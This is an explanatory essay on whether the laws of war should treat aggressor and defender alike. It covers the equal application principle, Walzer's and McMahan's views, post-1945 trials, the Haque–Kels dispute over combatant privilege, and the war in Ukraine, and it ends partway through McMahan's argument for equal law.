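# Should the laws of war treat both sides alike when only one side is in the right?

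## What does it mean to say that the laws of war are symmetric?

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the body of treaties and custom that governs whom armies may attack, which weapons they may use, and how they must treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians. The main texts are the Hague Conventions, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. These rules are symmetric, meaning that both sides of a war have the same permissions, prohibitions and protections. A soldier in an invading army has the same legal rights in battle as a soldier fighting off the invasion.

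Many philosophers now think that those two soldiers are far from morally equal. Most of these philosophers also believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, that the law needs no substantial change, but others want it to follow morality more closely. Still other philosophers deny that the two soldiers differ morally at all.

### Two bridges

Suppose State A invades State B without justification. A bomber crew from A destroys a bridge that B's army holds, and a bomber crew from B destroys a bridge that A's army holds. Both bridges carry ammunition to the front. Each strike kills 12 soldiers and 4 civilians. The crews use the same bombs and take the same care.

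The rules that decide whether these strikes were lawful are in the first Additional Protocol, and *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) identifies the relevant passages. Article 48 requires each party to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct its operations only against military objectives, such as a bridge that supplies the front. Article 51 prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers and philosophers call this *in bello* proportionality, and here it means weighing 4 civilian deaths against the military value of cutting a supply line. Article 43 gives combatants the right to take part in hostilities. The preamble adds that the rules apply regardless of how the conflict began or what each side is fighting for, which is known as the equal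 application principle.

A lawyer who knows the facts of both strikes can therefore assess them without knowing which crew belongs to the aggressor. If 4 deaths were excessive at one bridge, they were also excessive at the other. Symmetry guarantees only that equal facts receive equal verdicts, so both strikes could be unlawful. If B's army shoots down A's crew and captures them, they become prisoners of war, and B may not put them on trial for a lawful attack.

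### Resort and conduct, morality and law

A's war is still illegal, but under a separate set of rules. The rules on when a state may resort to war are called *jus ad bellum*, and the rules on how it may fight are called *jus in bello*. IHL is the legal *jus in bello*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, describes it in *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* as independent of the reasons for a war. Those reasons fall under the United Nations Charter, which allows a state to use force against another only when the Security Council has authorised it or in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Only A has broken the Charter.

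Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, explains the difference in terms of grammar. We use an adjective to call a war just or unjust, and an adverb to say that an army is fighting it justly or unjustly. In his view the two judgments are logically independent, since a defender can massacre prisoners and an aggressor can keep every rule. *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust* calls this separation the "independence thesis". It uses "symmetry thesis" for the claim that soldiers on the wrong side have the same rights to fight and kill as soldiers on the right side. Philosophers have usually accepted both, but one can agree that B's army can commit crimes in a just war without agreeing that A's army has any right to bomb bridges in an unjust one.

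Both resort to war and conduct in war can be judged morally as well as legally, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing up the two kinds of judgment. The usual moral list for resort to war, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has six conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality between the good a war does and the harm it causes, and last resort. The Security Council could authorize a war that fails several of them. The traditional moral principles for conduct are discrimination between soldiers and civilians, proportionality, and the use of the least harmful means that will do the job. These look much like the legal rules.

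This resemblance can lead people to assume that the law of conduct in war simply states its morality. The philosopher Jeff McMahan complains in *Laws of War* that writers have conflated the two for centuries. He argues that people design law to serve certain purposes and can change it when it serves them badly, whereas morality is mostly something we discover and does not change because a different one would be more convenient. He adds that even someone who thinks humans created morality must admit that nobody drafted and enacted it. So the statement that A's crew did nothing wrong is ambiguous. It may well be true under IHL, but the dispute is about whether the crew had a moral right to do what they did.

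### Do the two crews have the same moral rights?

Most of the terms used in this dispute are McMahan's. A just combatant fights in a war that has a just cause, and an unjust combatant fights in a war that lacks one. McMahan points out in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* that these terms leave out soldiers whose war has a just cause but is wrong for another reason, for instance because it was unnecessary or will do far more harm than the cause is worth. The terms also don't depend on how a soldier behaves in the war, so a pilot from B who machine-guns prisoners is still a just combatant, as well as a war criminal.

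The moral equality of combatants is the view that just and unjust combatants have the same moral rights, immunities and liabilities. A person is liable to attack when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be attacked in that way, so the attack does not wrong them. Being liable to harm is different from deserving it. McMahan explains that if someone deserves harm, there is a reason to inflict it whatever the consequences, whereas a person is liable to harm only if the harm serves some further purpose, such as stopping an unjust attack. A gunman who lies unconscious on the floor may deserve punishment, but he is not liable to be shot, because shooting him would not prevent any harm.

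Walzer defends moral equality. He holds that everyone starts with a right to life, and that soldiers on either side lose it by becoming a danger to other people, while civilians, who threaten nobody, keep it. He also argues that ordinary soldiers did not choose the war, usually believe what their government has told them about it, and face men in the same position. In his view, the war is the crime of those who ordered it. His test case is Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, who burned an order to kill enemy soldiers found behind German lines. Walzer says that we praise Rommel for this, and that the praise would make no sense if every killing his troops did in battle were already murder. The chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg argued instead that killings in an illegal war are no different from those of a band of robbers. Walzer thinks hardly anyone really judges soldiers that way.

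Revisionists, the philosophers who reject moral equality, reply that people do not lose the right to life merely by posing a threat. A woman who fights back against a murderer threatens his life, but nobody thinks he may therefore kill her in self-defence. Likewise, the 12 soldiers on B's bridge were resisting an unjustified invasion, so they had lost no rights and A's crew wronged them all. A's crew also killed 4 civilians as a side effect, which can be proportionate only if the attack achieves some good that outweighs those deaths. Lazar regards this as the simplest and most telling objection to moral equality, because the success of an unjust army is itself an evil and so cannot outweigh anything. On the revisionist view, only B's crew had any right to attack, because the 12 soldiers they killed shared responsibility for an unjustified threat, and the defence of B can be weighed against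 the 4 civilian deaths they caused.

Another argument for moral equality is that soldiers consent to the risk, as boxers do. McMahan answers with the example of a young Pole who enlists on hearing that the Nazis have invaded. By putting on a uniform he upholds a convention that draws fire away from civilians, but it would be absurd to say that he has given the Germans permission to kill him. Even if he had, his consent could not cover the civilians who die beside him, so the analogy with boxing is not much use.

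The revisionist verdict on A's crew seems to deserve more confidence than the one on B's. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, finds the critique of moral equality persuasive but doubts McMahan's alternative, that people become liable to be killed through moral responsibility for an unjustified threat. Some of the 12 soldiers on A's bridge may be frightened conscripts who have contributed almost nothing to the invasion, while A's taxpayers and munitions workers have contributed something. If a small share of responsibility is enough for liability, many of A's civilians are liable too. If a large share is required, B's crew have probably killed some soldiers who were not liable. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to say exactly whom B may kill, but it does not give A's crew a right to kill anyone.

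Walzer, the revisionists and the law agree about more than the argument suggests:

| | International law | Walzer | Revisionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to war | A acted unlawfully, B lawfully | A acted wrongly, B did not | A acted wrongly, B did not |
| Bombing the bridge | The same rules for both crews | The same moral rights for both crews | Only B's crew had a right to attack |

### How the two bodies of rules came apart

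The classical just war writers would not have recognised the lower left-hand cell of that table. Many of them were theologians, and they asked whether a soldier did right to kill, as they would of anyone who kills. According to McMahan, attention moved from individuals to states as the "law of nations", which rested increasingly on agreement among sovereigns, displaced the older doctrine. The chapter *Jus in Bello in Historical and Philosophical Perspective* says that rules of conduct came to dominate the literature in roughly the early or middle seventeenth century, while the *jus ad bellum*, in the historian Geoffrey Best's phrase, "withered on the bough". By the nineteenth century the law permitted states to go to war as a matter of policy. The American lawyer Amos Hershey wrote in 1906 that from a purely legal standpoint wars are neither just nor unjust.

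Modern IHL began in that period. Kolb (2013), in *The main epochs of modern international humanitarian law since 1864*, notes that scholars normally date it from the founding of the Red Cross after the battle of Solferino. Symmetric rules needed no special defence then, because if A and B had the same legal freedom to make war, there was no wrongdoer for the law of conduct to treat differently. Walzer himself observes that the rules rested at first on the equality of sovereign states, not of soldiers. After two world wars, the Charter of 1945 made aggression unlawful, so A and B were no longer legally equal in going to war, but the rules of conduct stayed symmetric and the treaties of 1949 and 1977 greatly extended them.

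*Origin of the twin terms jus ad bellum/jus in bello* (1997) traces the Latin names for the law on going to war and the law on conduct in war to the time of the League of Nations, between the world wars, rather than to medieval writers, as Walzer does. It finds that the terms were rare until the late 1940s. There was little need for a pair of names while there was almost no law on when states could go to war.

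This symmetry is a legal anomaly. In the criminal law of most countries, a man who starts a murderous fight may not plead self-defence against his victim's resistance, and the Charter gives the right of self-defence to the state under attack but not to the attacker. McMahan finds it curious that only the law of conduct takes no side. Walzer sees little to explain, because he thinks the two crews have equal moral rights and the law gives them equal legal rights. Revisionists, however, think IHL permits A's crew to kill 12 people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. McMahan shares that view, yet he thinks the law should go on permitting the killing, at least for now. Revisionists therefore have to explain what could justify a law that ignores the large moral difference they see between the crews.

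## How can the law forbid aggression and still give the aggressor equal rights?

The UN Charter makes A's invasion unlawful, yet the equal application principle gives A's bomber crew the same rights in battle as B's crew. Many lawyers, including those at the ICRC, call this principle the equality of belligerents.

### What the treaties provide

Article 1, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions, requires states to respect the Convention "in all circumstances". The phrase is vague, but the ICRC's commentary clarifies that the wounded have the same claim to care whether the war is one of aggression or of resistance to aggression (quoted in Koutroulis, 2013, *And Yet It Exists*). According to the commentary on Article 2, which sets out when the Conventions apply, a state cannot escape them by pleading self-defence.

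The first Additional Protocol is more explicit. Its preamble states that nothing in the Protocol or the Conventions legitimises or authorises aggression, or any other use of force that breaches the Charter. It then reaffirms that these treaties apply fully to everyone they protect, with no adverse distinction based on the origin of the conflict or on the causes "espoused by or attributed to" the parties. The word "attributed" means that A's soldiers keep their protection even if every other government agrees that A is the aggressor.

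The two paragraphs are compatible because a rule can govern how something is done without permitting it. A bank robber must stop at red lights as he drives away, but stopping doesn't make the robbery legal. A speaker at the Geneva conference of 1949 likewise said that an aggressor that treats prisoners correctly is still waging an illegal war and still faces sanctions and reparations.

The comparison with the robber fails at one point, though, because he commits murder if he shoots a guard, while A's crew has combatant privilege, the immunity from prosecution for acts of war that comply with IHL. So the law gives the aggressor's soldiers a real benefit, and we need to explain why the illegality of their war doesn't cancel it.

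### Could the aggressor keep the duties and lose the rights?

Bugnion (2002), in *Just wars, wars of aggression and international humanitarian law*, considers two ways of making the law of conduct depend on who started the war. The first treats aggression as a crime that no rules can regulate, so IHL stops applying to both sides. He rejects this because under the UN Charter a war can hardly begin without somebody's aggression, so states would have written rules that never apply. The second leaves the aggressor with all its duties but no rights, while the victim has no duties toward the aggressor. In 1974, North Vietnam submitted a detailed version of this second approach to the conference that drafted the Additional Protocols. The conference instead adopted by consensus the paragraph that bans distinctions based on the cause, and Vietnam joined Protocol I in 1981.

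Supporters of the second proposal appeal to an old maxim, *ex injuria jus non oritur*, meaning that nobody acquires rights by breaking the law. Bugnion answers that a soldier's rights come from the treaties and not from the war, just as a homeowner's claim after a fire comes from the insurance policy and the fire only triggers it. The analogy is weak, because an insurer will not pay an owner who set the fire himself, and an aggressor closely resembles that owner. Bugnion's argument about who would bear the penalty is stronger. The leaders who planned the war are out of reach while it lasts, so the wounded, the prisoners and the people of occupied towns would suffer in their place. He adds that even a criminal keeps the protection of the criminal code, and that a state's guilt does not make all its citizens criminals.

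He also finds it contradictory to treat every act of A's soldiers as a crime while asking them to tell lawful acts of war from war crimes. That seems overstated. Criminal law punishes a robber who kills more heavily than one who doesn't, and nobody takes this as approval of robbery. There is still a practical worry that soldiers who are already criminals might not bother to restrain themselves.

Somebody would also have to name the aggressor. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, accepted that a war cannot be just on both sides. But he argued that sovereign states have no judge above them and that both may sincerely believe they are in the right, so in doubtful cases the law must treat both as fighting lawfully. Today the UN Security Council can identify an aggressor, but any of its five permanent members can veto the finding. Bugnion cites the start of the Korean War in 1950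 and Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 as times when the Council could act. He also complained that states had no binding definition of aggression. They adopted one for the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2010, but a definition doesn't settle who applies it during the fighting. If A and B decided for themselves, each would name the other as the aggressor and claim to be free of the rules.

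Vattel's reasoning covers only doubtful cases, but the modern principle also covers clear ones. For the clear cases, lawyers usually turn to Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor of international law. In *The Limits of the Operation of the Law of War* (1953), he called it "impossible to visualise" hostilities in which only one army had to obey the rules and only its enemy was protected by them. If B could lawfully execute captured pilots, for example, A would gain nothing by sparing B's.

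Lauterpacht's claim is a prediction about how armies behave and doesn't depend on what an aggressor deserves, so people who disagree about the morality of war can share it. McMahan (2006), in *Morality, Law, and the Relation Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello*, defends neutral rules only on the ground that they have better consequences than rules that favour the just side. But Lauterpacht's "impossible" is too strong, because in most civil wars the government may prosecute rebels merely for fighting, yet the rules of conduct bind both sides.

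The British scholar Adam Roberts (2008) makes a more careful practical case in *The equal application of the laws of war*. He calls the alternative to equal application "unsound in conception, impossible to implement effectively, and dangerous in its effects". He limits the principle to wars between states, and within them to people entitled to take a direct part in the fighting. He acknowledges that the character of recent wars and the way people now argue about war have put the principle under serious pressure, and that some variations may be inevitable. He still defends it because, he argues, no other practical basis for moderation in war is as strong, or is likely to become available.

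### The trials after 1945

The victors of the Second World War could have abandoned the principle of equal rights. The Charter of the Nuremberg Tribunal made it a crime to plan or wage a war of aggression and held individuals responsible for it. But as Bugnion notes, the Charter kept this crime separate from war crimes. The British prosecutor compared German soldiers to a band of robbers, but that view did not become law.

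American judges explained why in later trials at Nuremberg. In the 1947 trial of Nazi judges and justice officials, they reasoned that if every act that is legal in a defensive war were illegal in an aggressive one, every soldier who had marched into occupied territory under orders would be a murderer. Courts could then no longer use the rules of land warfare to judge anyone's guilt.

The defendants in the Hostages Trial of 1947–48 were German generals who had commanded troops in Yugoslavia, Greece and elsewhere. The prosecutors argued that an army that had invaded illegally gained no rights as an occupier. The judges agreed that the invasions were criminal but denied that this made every act of the occupying forces a crime. They held that an occupier and the population under it have the same duties towards each other whether or not the occupation is lawful. They still convicted Field Marshal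 Wilhelm List and others of killing hostages and prisoners.

Equal treatment did put people who had resisted the Germans at a disadvantage. If a lawful and an unlawful occupier have the same powers, both may punish civilians who take up arms, and the judges held that partisans who did not meet the legal conditions for belligerents could face execution. Denmark tried to change this at the Geneva conference of 1949. Koutroulis reports its argument that, since aggressive war was now illegal, civilians who fought an invader in good faith were doing nothing illegal and deserved to be treated as prisoners of war when captured. The British delegates replied that "a war is still a war in the eyes of international law", however it began, and the Danish proposal failed. The new Convention did give prisoner-of-war status to organised resistance movements, but on the same conditions whichever side was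 the aggressor: their members had to have a responsible commander, wear a distinctive sign, carry arms openly and keep the laws of war.

### Mandel's attack on "aggressors' rights"

Mandel (2011), in *Aggressors' Rights*, disputes that the treaties establish equality. He argues that the principle has a weak basis in law and conflicts with the legacy of Nuremberg. In his view, an aggressor cannot plead military necessity, and a victim of aggression can have wider rights in the conduct of the war. He cites a passage from Lauterpacht in support. He also argues that the treaty protections belong to those who suffer the effects of war, such as the inhabitants of occupied territory and the targets of attacks. A treaty could promise those people equal care without giving the two armies equal freedom to attack.

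The preamble's wording gives Mandel some support, since it refers to persons whom the treaties protect, and A's crew is not among them while it is dropping bombs. But Koutroulis replies that being the target of an attack is different from being the victim of aggression. When B strikes back, A's people become the targets, so the same paragraph covers them. The right to take part in hostilities under Article 43 also counts against Mandel's argument, because it has no exception for an aggressor's soldiers.

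Practice also supports Koutroulis's position. He cites military manuals from Britain, Germany, Australia, the United States and several other countries. The manuals are limited evidence, because armies that expect to fight abroad have an obvious interest in equal rights. A statement by Cameroon is stronger evidence. Cameroon complained to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1995 that Nigeria was occupying Cameroonian territory, so it had good reason to argue that an unlawful occupier has no standing under IHL. Instead, it quoted the Hostages judgment with approval. The League of Arab States likewise told the court in 2004, in the proceedings on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, that IHL applies equally to an aggressor and its victim.

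Koutroulis's position is therefore much stronger as an account of existing law. Mandel could still be right that the law is too generous to aggressors, but that would be a reason to change the law and does not show that states have changed it.

### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

Mandel's best judicial evidence is the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of such weapons must be compatible with IHL. They then split seven to seven on a further paragraph, which passed by the president's casting vote. In that paragraph, the court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL, but that it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which the survival of a state was at stake.

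Only a state with a right of self-defence could invoke such an exception. If the exception exists, B might lawfully save itself with a weapon that A could never lawfully use, and the law of conduct would no longer treat both sides alike. Mandel reads the paragraph as confirming that equality between aggressor and victim has little legal weight.

The judges said that they could not decide the question, which is different from finding that an exception exists. Earlier in the opinion they wrote that force which is proportionate as self-defence must also comply with IHL to be lawful, so a defender has to pass two separate tests. Six states, including India, Mexico and New Zealand, had also told the court during its two sets of proceedings on nuclear weapons that IHL applies to both sides alike. Still, if the judges had applied their earlier statement consistently, the survival of the state should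 have made no difference to the answer under IHL. Their hesitation left the principle unsettled where a defender has most to lose, but this does not affect conventional attacks, such as the bombing of a bridge.

### Does every death in an aggressive war violate the right to life?

A different challenge comes from human rights law. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, even in wartime. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, adopted a new interpretation of the article, General Comment 36. The Committee wrote that lethal force consistent with IHL and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary". A few paragraphs later it wrote that a state whose aggression results in loss of life automatically violates Article 6.

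These passages appear to conflict when applied to the two bridges. A's crew complied with IHL, so the deaths it caused should not be arbitrary, yet they resulted from an act of aggression. The first passage resolves the conflict because it requires force to be consistent with IHL *and* with other applicable law, and A's invasion breaches the Charter. In the UN Human Rights Committee's drafting record, the rapporteur, Yuval Shany, likewise explained that a breach of the IHL rules on precaution and proportionality would always be an arbitrary deprivation of life, but that compliance with them would not guarantee compliance with human rights law.

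A therefore violated the right to life of the people its crew killed, apparently including the 12 soldiers, although the crew's attack was lawful under IHL. This is close to what revisionists believe about A, but it falls short of their full view because the state, rather than the crew, committed the violation. B still may not try the crew for the attack, and B's forces gain no extra permission to kill. The Committee also did not say whose deaths count, so its wording does not exclude A's own conscripts, who also die as a result of A's aggression.

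General comments carry authority but do not bind states, so governments can reject the Committee's reading. If they accept it, the same rules of conduct still apply to both sides, but the aggressor also faces a separate claim for lives lost, including those that IHL allowed its soldiers to take.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is about as clear a case of aggression as the law is likely to face. It also supports Bugnion's doubts about who would name the aggressor. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion the day after it began. The General Assembly then condemned Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, but under the Charter that judgment is not binding. Russia claimed to be acting in self-defence.

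Governments and courts have dealt with the aggression and the fighting separately. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. Its statute covers people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, which leaves out ordinary soldiers. Ukrainian courts had convicted some rank-and-file fighters of waging aggressive war, but in February 2024 the Grand Chamber of Ukraine's Supreme Court limited that offence to people with similar control.

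In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for indiscriminate attacks and for killing civilians and soldiers who were out of the fight. International humanitarian law protects the same groups of people from Ukrainian forces, and the UN human rights office has documented both sides torturing prisoners.

The clearest application of the principle is the arrest warrants that the ICC issued in March 2024 for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges accepted that some of the installations might have been military objectives, but found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm from striking them was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage Russia anticipated. They would have had to make the same comparison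 for a Ukrainian strike on a Russian power station, because the test does not depend on which side is the aggressor.

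## Does the law give soldiers a right to kill, or only immunity from prosecution?

B has captured A's airmen, who parachuted out after bombing the bridge. They killed 16 people in an illegal invasion, but combatant privilege means B may not try them for murder. Lawyers agree on this but disagree about why. International law may have permitted the crew to kill, or it may only prevent B from punishing them. The answer determines how far the law conflicts with the revisionist view that the crew had no right to attack.

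### Who has the privilege and how a soldier loses it

The main text is Article 43(2) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Under it, members of a party's armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, which means that "they have the right to participate directly in hostilities". The armed forces include every organised group under a command responsible to that party, even if the enemy doesn't recognise that party's government. Civilians and rebels in a civil war don't have this right.

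The privilege does not cover war crimes, but a soldier who commits one keeps his status as a combatant. If a member of A's crew had also machine-gunned wounded men, B could try him for that. He would still be a prisoner of war, and B still could not try him for bombing the bridge.

Soldiers lose prisoner-of-war status mainly through disguise. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. The Protocol accepts that some fighters, such as guerrillas, cannot always do this. It then requires only that they carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. A fighter captured while breaking even this rule forfeits the right to be a prisoner of war. On the usual reading, the captor may then try him merely for having fought, but must still give him protections equivalent to a prisoner of war's, including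 at his trial. A soldier who spies out of uniform also loses prisoner-of-war status, but generally only if he is caught before he rejoins his own army. Mercenaries never have the combatant's privilege, but a person counts as a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions of the definition, including a motive of private gain and a promise of far higher pay than ordinary soldiers receive.

A captured fighter who claims to be a prisoner of war is presumed to be one, and if there is any doubt, he keeps that status until a tribunal decides. His captors may hold him until the fighting ends, to keep him out of the war rather than to punish him.

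### Four meanings of "a right"

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for several legal relations. Three of these relations, plus the possibility that the law is silent, give four ways to read the soldier's right to take part in hostilities.

If you lend a neighbour 50 dollars, you have a claim-right to the money because the neighbour has a duty to repay it. If A's crew had a claim-right to kill, other people, most obviously the soldiers on the bridge, would have a duty to let the crew kill. But those soldiers may fire back, so the law cannot be giving the crew that claim-right. Otsuka (2011), in *Licensed to Kill*, describes a narrower claim that soldiers could have, a claim not to be punished for fighting, although the enemy may still do everything possible to stop them.

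A liberty to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. When two strangers see a coin on the pavement, each is at liberty to pick it up, and neither has to stand aside for the other. If the law gives soldiers a liberty to kill, A's crew had no duty to leave the bridge alone and B's gunners had no duty to leave the aircraft alone. This fits battle well, because both sides can have the liberty at once. It would also mean the crew broke no legal duty to the 12 soldiers they killed.

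An immunity protects a person from somebody else's legal power. A foreign diplomat who drives home drunk has committed an offence, but the local courts have no power to convict him. On this reading, B's courts have no power to convict A's crew, which leaves open whether the crew had a duty not to bomb the bridge.

IHL may neither forbid nor authorise the attack, as a swimming pool's rules may do with theft. A swimmer who steals a watch breaks no pool rule, but he is still a thief. On this reading, the crew complied with IHL, but whether the attack was lawful depends on other rules, such as the UN Charter and human rights law. Killing people and blowing up bridges are crimes in B, so anyone who favours this reading has to add an immunity to protect the crew from trial.

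A soldier could also have a liberty without an immunity. The *Lieber Code*, instructions the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War, accepts deception as a legitimate means of war but lets the enemy execute people caught in "clandestine or treacherous attempts" to injure it. The standard view is that combatants have both the liberty and the immunity. *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Bosch, 2014) states as a general rule that combatants are authorised to take part in hostilities and immune from prosecution for doing so.

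Nobody in this debate thinks that IHL itself required A's crew to spare the bridge, assuming the attack was proportionate. The disagreement is about whether IHL also cancels duties that other parts of international law would otherwise impose.

### Haque's argument for immunity

In *A Right to Fight?*, a post for the online law journal Just Security, Rutgers law professor Adil Haque describes the right in Article 43(2) as a limited immunity from punishment by the enemy state. He argues that both sides in a war are equal in the restraints that bind and protect them, but not in what the law authorises them to do.

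Haque's best evidence is the preamble's statement that the Protocol does not authorise aggression. If Article 43(2) authorised A's crew to bomb the bridge, it would seem to authorise part of A's aggression. Haque also argues, in another post on Just Security, that international law cannot authorise and prohibit the same act at the same time. The privilege gives only limited protection to a general who directs an illegal invasion. The invaded state may not try him under its own criminal law for acts of war that comply with IHL, but he can still face prosecution under international law for the crime of aggression.

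Haque also points out that soldiers can act illegally without violating IHL. A pilot who bombs a lawful target without his commander's authorisation faces a court martial, as does a soldier who breaks rules of engagement that are stricter than IHL. These cases show only that a soldier's own state can add restrictions. Haque relies on the Charter to argue that international law itself withholds permission.

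That step is open to challenge, because the Charter forbids *A* to use force and does not mention A's pilots. Haque also agrees that ordinary soldiers cannot commit the crime of aggression. So it is hard to name a rule of international law that an ordinary pilot breaks by bombing the bridge. He may have a liberty after all, because no international rule against aggression applies to him personally. But that liberty would not be a permission from IHL, and it would not make A's attack lawful.

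### The argument for a real permission

Charles Kels, a US Air Force major writing in a personal capacity, replied in Just Security's *Letter to the Editor* that Haque was describing the law as he would like it to be. Kels holds that international humanitarian law both restrains soldiers and licenses them to harm one another. He writes that states, scholars and international organisations have long understood it to allow attacks on enemy combatants at any time and place.

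No article of the Protocol expressly grants a right to kill. Articles 48 and 51 restrict what armies may attack, and Kels infers a permission partly from what they leave unrestricted. Haque answers that a speed limit of 75 miles per hour doesn't permit anyone to drive at 70 while drunk or without a licence. Kels had asked whether such a limit at least in some way permits driving at 70, and it surely does, as far as speed is concerned. IHL permits the attack on the bridge in the same limited sense, but that permission is too weak to cancel a duty under any other law.

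Kels's view has better support in history. Article 57 of the *Lieber Code* provides that once a government has armed a man and he has taken the soldier's oath, "his killing, wounding, or other warlike acts are not individual crimes or offenses". This goes further than an immunity, under which the act is still an offence. A diplomat who drives drunk, for example, commits an offence even though the local courts cannot punish him. Under Article 41 of the Code, ordinary national law has no effect between armies in the field.

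But the Code's reason for treating captured soldiers this way no longer holds. Article 67 says that the law of nations allows every sovereign government to make war on another, so captors must apply the usual rules to their prisoners even if they regard the enemy government as a "wanton and unjust assailant". Since 1945 the Charter has denied governments that freedom. The Code is good evidence that the privilege began as a real permission, but much weaker evidence that it still is one. Even in 1863 the permission was only a legal one, since the Code adds that men who fight each other in a public war remain moral beings, responsible to one another and to God.

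Kels's other main argument is that human rights advocates object when governments apply IHL outside war, because they fear it will allow more killing. If Haque were right, Kels argues, they should want IHL to apply everywhere and always, since it could only add restrictions. Haque thinks their fear is mistaken. In his view, IHL is still useful because it binds armed groups that human rights law may not reach and gives soldiers more detailed guidance than a general ban on arbitrary killing.

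The two readings have different consequences for a soldier who finds an unarmed enemy fighter he could safely capture. Haque says that IHL doesn't forbid him to shoot but that human rights law does. Kels thinks this casts doubt on a basic permission soldiers depend on, to attack enemy fighters because of their status rather than what they are doing at that moment.

Haque's reading fits the preamble better. Kels replies that the preamble only keeps the two bodies of law apart, so that armies must fight by the rules even when their side is in the wrong, but this does not explain why the drafters denied that the Protocol authorises aggression. Kels more accurately describes how lawyers and soldiers usually understand the law, and many philosophers understand it the same way. In *The Morality and Law of War*, for example, Lazar describes legal equality as giving soldiers on both sides the same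 permissions.

### How much of the conflict with morality disappears?

McMahan also reads the law as permitting unjust combatants to kill just ones, and for now he would keep that permission rather than make such killing a crime. He therefore has to explain how a morality that gives serious weight to rights could support a law that permits what may amount to murder.

The law could also refuse to punish the killings without permitting them. *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War* (2021), by the philosopher Philipp Gisbertz-Astolfi, defends this option. A state may likewise decline to prosecute a foreign diplomat for a crime, or an unusually mature child below the age of criminal responsibility, without implying that either had a right to do what they did. In his example, a Polish soldier and a German soldier face each other during Germany's invasion of Poland. Both are immune from prosecution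 if they obey the rules of conduct, but only the Polish soldier has a legal justification for killing.

If this is right, much of the apparent conflict between the law and revisionist morality disappears. Revisionists believe that A's crew wronged the 12 soldiers on the bridge, but the crew can still be immune from prosecution. Revisionists also believe that B's crew acted rightly, which is consistent with the law because B's right of self-defence under the Charter gives its soldiers an authorisation that A's soldiers lack. Haque thinks that ordinary soldiers in an aggressive war act wrongly, although it may be unjust to blame or punish them.

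Otsuka draws nearly the opposite conclusion from McMahan's premise. He argues that if the law permits A's crew to kill, and there are good moral reasons for having that law, then the crew also has a moral right of some kind. His evidence is our attitude to ordinary German soldiers after the Second World War. He doubts that most people would have wanted to try them even if trials would not have prolonged the war and courts could have matched each sentence to the soldier's guilt. He does not think the soldiers' excuses fully explain this, because we punish terrorists and war criminals even though they often have equally good excuses. He thinks the difference is that the German soldiers had a justified legal licence to fight.

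A justified immunity would explain the same attitude. If the law has assured soldiers that they will not face trial for fighting within the rules, trying them afterwards is open to a strong objection, whether or not the law ever permitted the killing. The moral right that Otsuka defends is mainly a right not to be punished. He accepts that a German conscript who realised that his side was in the wrong ought to have deserted, sabotaged his side or at least harmed as few enemy soldiers as he could.

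Some conflict between law and morality remains even if the law grants only immunity. McMahan thinks that most soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have at best a partial excuse. If so, some of A's airmen may be morally liable to punishment, and the law protects them from it.

The law's prohibitions are a further source of conflict because they bind B as much as A. McMahan believes it could occasionally be right for just combatants to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war, if this would do more for their cause than attacking soldiers. IHL forbids such killings. Haque and Kels agree about the prohibition, so settling their dispute would not remove this conflict.

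The crew may also have a legal duty under A's own law to fly the mission. Finlay, a critic of Haque, argues that soldiers need moral guidance independent of the law, partly so that they know when to object to a legal duty to fight. A pilot who refuses to bomb the bridge because he thinks the invasion is wrong can face a court martial at home, and combatant privilege won't help him because it protects him only from the enemy's courts.

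## Why do philosophers who reject moral equality still want equal law?

McMahan wants to keep equal law for a practical reason. He predicts that a law favouring just combatants would lead to more wrongful killing than the present law, because most unjust combatants would think it favoured them. Lazar finds similar arguments in other revisionists, including Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe. These philosophers can therefore believe that A's crew had no moral right to bomb the bridge and still want to keep the rules that allowed it.

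### McMahan's argument, step by step

McMahan makes the argument in several works, and its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Most soldiers on both sides believe that their own cause is just.
2. While the war lasts, no authority that both sides accept can correct those who are wrong.
3. Soldiers on the unjust side will therefore use any permission that the law reserves for the just side.
4. Making it a crime merely to fight in an unjust war would deter few soldiers, and it would give victors a legal excuse for vengeance.
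5. Soldiers who are immune from prosecution as long as they keep the rules have a reason to keep them.
6. The law should therefore give both sides the same permissions and prohibitions, even where morality would treat them differently.

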